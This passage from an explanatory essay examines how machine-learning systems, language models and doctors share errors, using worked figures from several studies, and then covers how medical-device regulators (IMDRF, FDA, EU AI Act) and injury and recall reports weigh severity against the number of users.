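Those models predicted different things about a person, whereas a second opinion concerns the same question. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied systems that customers were already using, from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Its eleven datasets covered three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands, and judging whether a text was positive or negative. Three systems attempted each task.

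The table shows four of the eleven sets. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates.

| Set of examples | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Joint-failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% | 4.0 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 4.9 |
| Shopping reviews (SHOP) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.09% | 43 |
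| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3.0 |

Across all eleven sets, the ratio ranges from about 3 to more than 100. The highest values come from two sets of spoken commands on which all three systems failed in about 1% of cases or fewer.

In most of the sets, the other two systems were both also wrong in roughly half of the cases that the most accurate system got wrong. This figure is more useful to someone seeking a second opinion. In the other half, trying both alternatives would have produced at least one right answer, though the user would still have had to recognise it.

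Improving a system did little for the people whom all three had failed. Toups and colleagues looked at every case in which a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. The other two systems had both failed on 27% of the examples that the system got wrong in the first year, but on only 10% of those it then corrected. On one set of Chinese reviews, the error rate of Amazon's system fell by 2.5 percentage points. It corrected 78 examples that both rivals had got wrong but newly failed on another 78 that both had got wrong, so the number of examples that all three failed did not change.

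Hard examples explain part of the overlap. In another set of faces, each labelled by ten people, the systems were more likely to fail together on pictures the labellers disagreed about. But all three systems also failed together on some faces that nearly all the labellers agreed on. Difficulty alone would usually account for the overlap only if 20% to 30% of examples were two to five times as hard as the average. The researchers could not test whether the systems shared training data or components, because the companies disclosed too little.

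### Two models, two dermatologists and 656 images

Toups and colleagues also compared two models with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The models and dermatologists classified each lesion as cancerous or not, and biopsies provided the correct answers. Neither model had been trained on these images.

| Dermatologists' answers | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 356 | 54% |
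| One right, one wrong | 145 | 22% |
| Both wrong | 155 | 24% |

These counts imply an average error rate of about 35%. If their errors had been independent, the two dermatologists would both have been wrong on at most about 79 images, so their joint-failure ratio was at least 2. When one was wrong, the other was also wrong about 68% of the time.

The overlap between the two models' failures depended on skin tone. On the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. On the lightest skin, they failed together 1.5 points less often than they would have. The dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone, but it was higher than the models' in all three skin-tone groups, so the study does not show that a second dermatologist would have protected dark-skinned patients better than a second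 model.

The sample is small, with about 219 images per skin-tone group on average. If the models' errors were independent, chance alone would usually produce a gap of no more than about three points in a group of that size. So the 8.2-point gap is probably real, but the 1.5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The evidence about human error is even more limited, because it comes from only two dermatologists. They often made mistakes on the same images, but this doesn't show how often dermatologists in general do so. It also doesn't show how much of the overlap came from similar training and how much from misleading images. In a clinic, a dermatologist could also examine the patient and ask how the lesion had changed.

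A second opinion from a model had mixed value. On images that both dermatologists got right, the two models' errors were close to independent. On images that both dermatologists got wrong, the models were both wrong or both right more often than independence would predict. The researchers could not explain this pattern.

The Michigan sepsis figures allow a similar calculation for a model and the hospital's clinicians. The model missed 67% of sepsis patients, clinicians gave late or no antibiotics to 34%, and both failures happened to 27%. If the failures were independent, both would happen to 23%, so the ratio of observed to expected is 1.2. This ratio could not have exceeded 1.5 because the model missed so many patients, but the correlation between the two failures was also low, at about 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for the dermatologists. Clinicians at the bedside had information that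 the model lacked, whereas both dermatologists saw the same photograph.

### Whether language models give the same wrong answers

People can now easily put the same medical question to several chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 language models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

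In the group of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the larger group, whose questions mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. These figures measure how often a shared failure looks like agreement, whereas the joint-failure ratio measures how often two models are both wrong. If two chatbots both mislead the same 100 patients and give 60 of them the same wrong answer, only the other 40 will see a disagreement that might make them suspicious.

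Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People might also agree on those answers, but the study did not compare the models with people who answered the same questions.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because two models that both gave the right answer would be marked as making the same error. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study doesn't measure how much the errors of today's models overlap.

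The overlap also makes it risky to use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

A later study reports even greater similarity but measures it poorly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

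Both models' errors are measured from the same outcome, so they would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. Suppose one forecaster always answers 50% and another always answers 40%. Their errors are +0.5 and +0.4 when an event does not happen, and −0.5 and −0.6 when it does. The correlation is 1, even though neither forecaster uses any information about the events. The correlation of 0.77 therefore does not show that the models share 77% of their mistakes, or that a second model adds almost nothing.

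Spiro also looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors, using a large online community's forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. After accounting for movement towards the truth, the analysis found no detectable shift towards the models' answers. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The community also forecast much better than the models, so its members had little reason to copy them.

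### Training models to fail on different people

Hospitals that can train their models only on the same records may still be able to make the models' errors overlap less. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analysed this possibility mathematically in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, but did not test it on real data. They distinguished errors that come from the records from errors that come from random choices during training, such as a model's starting values.

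New random choices help with the second kind. Suppose a training method fails a particular patient 5% of the time and, when its random choices stay fixed, training on two different samples of records gives that patient the same answer 99% of the time. The theory then guarantees that, for at least 90% of samples, three models trained on the same sample with new random choices have a less than 1% chance of all failing the patient. But methods this stable can need far more records than ordinary ones.

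Cohen and colleagues conclude that giving each model its own share of the records is usually more efficient. If three models each have an independent 10% chance of failing a patient, all three will fail that patient 0.1% of the time. But each model learns from fewer records and may be less accurate on its own.

Neither method makes up for patients who are missing from the records. If a condition affects one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing nobody with it. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 records and to less than 1% with 5,000. Every model trained on a sample without these patients may fail them. The researchers proved that in the worst case only more data can solve this problem.

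### How a more accurate algorithm can worsen decisions

Monoculture can do harm even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for two employers who each hire one person from the same applicants. The employers choose in random order, and the second cannot hire the person the first hired.

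In an invented example, two employers each rank three applicants, two strong and one weak. Each employer's own staff notice only one of the strong applicants, at random. They rank that person first and the weak applicant second 80% of the time, and the weak applicant first the other 20%. An algorithm available to both employers always ranks a strong applicant first, but ranks the other one second only 25% of the time.

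| | Chance that each employer hires a strong applicant |
|---|---|
| Both rely on their own staff | 66% |
| One uses the algorithm, the other uses staff | 85% with the algorithm, 60% with staff |
| Both use the algorithm | 62.5% |

Each employer does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Both then do worse than if neither had adopted it, because the second employer to hire must usually take the shared ranking's poor second choice. If each employer's own staff had judged the applicants, the second would have had a better chance of noticing the strong applicant whom the first one missed.

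The theorem shows only that such losses are possible. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with 60 résumés, 30 job descriptions and 20 language models. Employers had the best results when they used the latest model from each of five companies. Those models' errors overlapped more than those of randomly selected models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Among the arrangements that used language models, a single model shared by all employers gave them the worst results.

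The theorem's main assumption is that once one employer hires a person, other employers can't. Diagnosis does not fit this assumption, because one hospital's correct diagnosis does not prevent another hospital from making one too. If every hospital adopts a more accurate diagnostic program, the average patient who sees one doctor will benefit. The assumption fits better when hospitals compete for the same staff, or when research teams compete to recruit the same patients. It does not fit the national liver score, because a single organisation makes the ranking. The theorem also assumes that human judgments are independent, which the dermatologists' results contradict.

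A related loss can still affect patients who seek second opinions. Suppose each doctor misdiagnoses 10% of patients, and any two doctors both misdiagnose 3%. All the doctors then start following a program that cuts their error rate to 5% but makes them misdiagnose the same people. The risk falls from 10% to 5% for patients who see one doctor. It rises from 3% to 5% for those who see two and can recognise the right answer when either doctor gives it. The program would increase the number of misdiagnosed patients only if more than 71% of patients sought a second opinion.

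### Doctors who follow the same guideline

Doctors can make the same mistake without sharing any software, because they learn from the same trials and follow the same guidelines. Suppose a guideline is wrong for 10% of patients. Each doctor independently follows it 80% of the time and makes no other mistakes, so each has an error rate of 8%. If their errors were independent, two doctors would both fail 0.64% of patients. Instead, they both fail 6.4%, a joint-failure ratio of 10. The second doctor gives the right advice to only one in five of the patients the first one failed.

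Guidance on beta-blockers before surgery is a real but disputed example. These drugs slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen, so starting them before an operation might prevent a heart attack. But they can lower blood pressure, which is dangerous for a patient who is losing blood. Guidelines recommended starting them in some patients, and researchers later questioned the trials behind that advice. Critics estimated that the advice had caused many deaths, but others disputed the estimate.

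Any such estimate depends on several uncertain figures. Suppose that a million patients a year are eligible, that the guideline leads doctors to start the drug in 40% of them, and that the drug raises the risk of death from 2% to 2.5%. The guideline would then cause 2,000 deaths a year. If it changed the treatment of only 10% of patients, it would cause 500. If it changed the treatment of 40% but the drug raised the risk to only 2.1%, it would cause 400. If the drug slightly lowered the risk, the guideline would save lives.

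The share of patients who received the drug because of the guideline is especially hard to establish. Some doctors would have prescribed it anyway, and others ignored the advice. Patients who already took beta-blockers for another reason do not belong in the count. A trial can measure the drug's effect on its participants, but not how many doctors across a continent changed their practice.

Doctors could hardly have noticed such an effect from their own patients. At the hypothetical rates, a surgical team that gave the drug to 200 patients a year would expect five deaths a year instead of four. Only a large trial or pooled records could reveal the difference.

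Correcting a guideline also takes longer than correcting software that one company controls. Waymo installed its school-bus update across its fleet in less than two weeks, but a committee that rewrites a guideline must rely on each doctor to read and follow the new advice. Doctors' reluctance to follow guidance can limit the damage from its errors, but it also deprives patients of the benefit of correct advice, as with the British patients who did not receive the statins that their heart-risk scores supported.

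## How regulators weigh severity and numbers

Regulators try to keep dangerous medical software off the market by checking the riskiest products most strictly. They base a product's risk class on how badly a wrong output could hurt a patient, and hardly consider how many patients the software handles. They rely on reports of harm to find faults that these checks miss.

### Sorting software by condition and role

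The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) proposes four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest). The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the output contributes to the decision:

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step | Output only informs |
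|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely treatment is vital to prevent death or long-term disability. Software "drives" care if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by spotting early signs of disease. It only "informs" care if its output will not lead to action soon. A program that diagnoses a skin lesion as malignant or benign is therefore in Category IV, while one that gives a doctor supplementary information about the lesion is in Category III. The forum puts a program that predicts heart disease or stroke in Category II, so QRISK2 probably belongs there too.

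The number of patients does not affect the category. A heart-risk calculator stays in Category II whether one clinic or a whole country uses it. The forum recognised that people can copy software widely, beyond the manufacturer's control, but it did not include the method of distribution in the two deciding factors. Its definitions mention public health, and one of its Category IV examples is software that screens for a pandemic, but that example concerns how far a disease can spread, not how many people use the software.

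The categories are a common vocabulary, and each country still sets its own legal classes.

### Combining severity with probability

Manufacturers also assess each way a product could cause harm. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, treats risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) gives an example severity scale that runs from negligible through minor, serious and critical to catastrophic.

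Probability is harder to rate because experts have not agreed on how to estimate the chance that software will fail. The forum suggests setting that chance to 1 and estimating the probability of harm from other factors. In the expected-harm formula, this means assuming an error rate of 100% and focusing on whether someone acts on the error and how badly it hurts the patient. This assumption is too pessimistic for scattered errors but accurate for patients with a disease the program always misses.

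Whether the number of people exposed affects the risk depends on what the probability refers to. If a program seriously harms one patient in 100,000, the risk to each patient is the same however many hospitals buy it. But the chance that it harms at least one patient is about 1% among 1,000 patients and more than 99.99% among a million. A manufacturer would therefore have reason to change its rating as sales grow if it rates the chance of harming anyone, but not if it rates the risk per patient.

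The 2025 document comes closer to considering scale than the 2014 one. In it, the forum asks manufacturers whether a software change will apply to one patient, one clinic, a country or several countries, and whether the software could become a single point of failure. It doesn't specify how the answers should change the category. One example is a program that looks for prediabetes in medical records and shows doctors only the patients above a risk threshold. No doctor reviews the patients it misses, but the forum still considers the risk fairly low because the condition develops slowly and routine care offers other chances to notice it.

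### The FDA's January 2026 guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first asks whether decision-support software is a medical device at all. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software escapes the device rules if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
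- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

None of these conditions concerns the number of patients, and they account for severity mostly through the urgency of the decision. The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. It also warns that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. It therefore still classifies software that alerts clinicians to sepsis as a medical device.

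A program that predicts heart attacks from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test fails the third condition, because it gives one specific result instead of a list of options. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if it meets the other conditions. If the same program predicted a heart attack within the next 24 hours, the FDA would still oversee it.

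This policy is looser than the one it replaced. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that the 2022 guidance treated any risk score for a specific disease as failing the third condition. They point out that the FDA has not said how far ahead a program must predict to avoid oversight, and that the agency can withdraw its leniency.

The FDA also recommends that such software identify the information it uses and point out missing or unexpected data. This might have helped British GPs notice that their heart-risk calculator had ignored a diagnosis.

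On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, a day after issuing the new guidance, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The corrected version of the new guidance, dated 29 January, still refers developers to the withdrawn document.

### Where European law considers numbers

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, takes numbers into account more directly. It sorts AI systems by risk and sets different requirements at each level for testing, training data, risk management and cybersecurity, as Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*. Before the European Commission adds a new use to the high-risk list, Article 7 requires it to consider criteria that include how intense the harm could be, whether it could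 affect many people and how easily it could be reversed. The article sets no minimum number of people, so a severe risk to a small group can still count.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident in Article 3 mainly by severity. One death or one case of serious harm to health is enough, but a headline that briefly confused a million people would not qualify on health grounds. Once the Act's high-risk duties take effect, Article 73 will require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. An error that affected hundreds of people could then lead to hundreds of reports if it seriously injured each of them, but might lead to none if it harmed each only slightly.

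The Act mentions user numbers most explicitly in its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Annex XIII lists the criteria for deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. The criteria include the number of users and technical measures such as the computing power used in training.

The table applies the three sets of rules to a heart-risk calculator and a chatbot:

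| Rules | Ten-year heart-risk calculator for doctors | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| International categories | Category II | No category unless the developer intends a medical use |
| FDA guidance | Probably no enforcement, if doctors can review the basis for the score | Not a device unless intended for a medical use |
| EU AI Act | Depends largely on how medical device law classes it | Rules for general-purpose models, with user numbers as one criterion |

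The international and American rules both start from what the developer intends the product to do. A general-purpose chatbot may therefore fall outside both, even if millions of people ask it about their health. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the FDA has not evaluated or authorised general commercial chatbots for clinical decision support. They conclude that the chatbots' clinical advice is unreliable and potentially dangerous. The lack of authorisation means that no regulator has checked the advice, but it is not evidence that the advice is bad.

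A chatbot designed to give patients medical advice would face stricter rules. The FDA treats software that gives such advice to patients or their carers as a medical device, though it chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Under the international scheme, a serious condition counts as critical if a member of the public uses the software without professional help. A chatbot that told people having asthma attacks whether to go to hospital would probably be in Category III, however many people used it.

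### What injury reports can establish

Some faults appear only after hospitals start using a product. The TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, illustrates how hard it is to trace injuries to software. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. The company said the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

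Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury during the system's first three years or so on the market. Since AI was added, the FDA has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Most of the injuries allegedly involved the system giving surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

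Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any alleged injuries. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims. FDA reports cannot settle the matter either, because they may be incomplete and are not designed to establish causes.

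The reports arrived one at a time, and even a real pattern among them could have several explanations. The AI might have misidentified a patient's anatomy, or the tracking equipment might have given the wrong position, which could also have happened before 2021. The same surgeon performed both operations in the lawsuits, eleven months apart. The two injuries are therefore weaker evidence of a software fault than injuries at unconnected hospitals would be, though they don't show that the surgeon made a mistake.

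The increase in reports is also hard to interpret without knowing how many operations used the system. The table uses invented numbers of operations, including 1,000 a year before the change, and treats the later reports as 100 over four years.

| Operations a year after the change | Reports per 1,000 operations, before | Reports per 1,000 operations, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
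| 20,000 | 2.7 | 1.25 |

The same reports could therefore mean that the rate rose ninefold, barely changed or fell by half. Even the correct number of operations would not be enough to work out the rate if people became more willing to report problems. Suppose surgeons reported one problem in ten before the change and half of all problems afterwards. The 8 earlier reports would then represent 80 problems in three years, and the 100 later ones would represent 200 in four. Problems per year would have roughly doubled, while reports per year rose ninefold.

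Reporting works best when a user can see the error. One FDA report on another product, Sonio Detect, alleged that its AI wrongly labelled parts of a fetus on ultrasound scans. A clinician can compare a label with the image, so a single report can give the manufacturer something specific to test. A GP who sees a slightly wrong heart-risk score can't tell that it is wrong, and so has no reason to report it.

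Reports can reveal a shared error if they are specific enough. Suppose a program always misses a particular disease, and 200 hospitals each see one missed case. If one hospital in ten reported its case, the regulator would receive 20 reports. An analyst could find the pattern if all 20 reports named the disease and the software version, but probably not if they mentioned only a missed diagnosis.

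### Recalls and ECRI's reporting scheme

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than an injury report, because a company or regulator has concluded that a product needs correction. A research letter in JAMA Health Forum in August 2025 linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. According to Reuters, 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

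The early recalls suggest that some products reached hospitals before anyone had tested them enough. But a recall count does not measure harm, because a fault that injured nobody counts as much as one that killed several patients. A fault in a device's hardware or labelling can also cause a recall even if the AI works properly. Early recalls can also be a sign of good monitoring. A company that finds a fault after two months has a worse record of early recalls than one that takes two years, although its product may have harmed far fewer people.

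In August 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI expanded its confidential reporting network to cover AI errors, malfunctions and near misses (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). Near misses are especially useful for finding errors shared across hospitals. If a pharmacist catches a wrong dose, the patient is unharmed, but the same fault may be causing wrong doses at other hospitals where nobody catches them.

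ECRI also surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for areas such as quality and safety. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9%, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or influenced care. Another 35% were unsure. The survey doesn't give an error rate per patient or per output, because it counted a leader who knew of one error the same as a leader who knew of many.

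The new scheme will have the same problem unless someone also counts how often hospitals use each product. Hospitals could often supply that number, because their computer systems usually record when a program runs. With that number and the software version, ECRI could notice if an update made errors more common.

### Whether duties should grow with the number of users

One argument for stricter duties on widely used software is that testing costs about the same however many people use it. Suppose a £1 million study would find a fault that seriously harms one patient in 100,000. If 10,000 patients will use the software, the study prevents an average of 0.1 serious harms, at a cost of £10 million per harm prevented. If ten million patients will use it, the study prevents an average of 100, at a cost of £10,000 each. The study is better value in the second case, although the risk to each patient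 is the same.

The main objection to extra checks is that they delay tools that would reduce harm. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it inhibited new decision-support tools by imposing conditions that the law arguably did not require. When the FDA loosened the guidance, its commissioner, Martin Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the agency has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores nobody has properly validated may endanger patients.

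Reviewing a product before release is worth the delay for some products but not others. Suppose a new program would prevent 100 serious harms a year, so 50 preventable harms would occur during a six-month review. Suppose also that a hidden fault would cause 1,000 harms before anyone noticed it. The review is worth the delay only if it has more than a 5% chance of finding such a fault.

Having more patients does not by itself change the 5% chance of finding the fault needed to justify the review. With ten times as many patients, the delay would cause 500 harms and the fault would cause 10,000. The case for delay becomes stronger only if harm from the fault grows faster than the number of patients, as it might if the fault injured more people than hospitals could treat. If the fault caused 20,000 harms, a 2.5% chance of finding it would justify the review.

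Duties that don't delay a product are therefore easier to defend as exposure grows. A company could release an update to a few hospitals first, record every use and compare the outcomes. More users also make monitoring more informative. A fault that harms one patient in 10,000 will probably harm nobody among the first 1,000 patients, but it will harm about 100 in a million. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that the FDA already lets manufacturers get advance approval for planned types of software change, so they don't have to apply again for each one. This can speed up corrections, but it can also bring faulty updates to patients sooner, which makes monitoring more important.

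Severity should remain the basis for a product's class, rather than the number of users. A program for a rare cancer may have only a few hundred users, but they need protection from a fatal error as much as people with a common disease do. A new product also has no users when a regulator must classify it. It makes more sense to set the initial checks by severity and then require more monitoring as more people use the product.

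Such monitoring would do little to find shared errors unless the FDA had staff with time to analyse the extra data that companies were required to send in. The agency has authorised at least 1,357 medical devices that use AI, twice as many as it had by the end of 2022. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up after losing key staff, though its parent department said it was trying to increase capacity.
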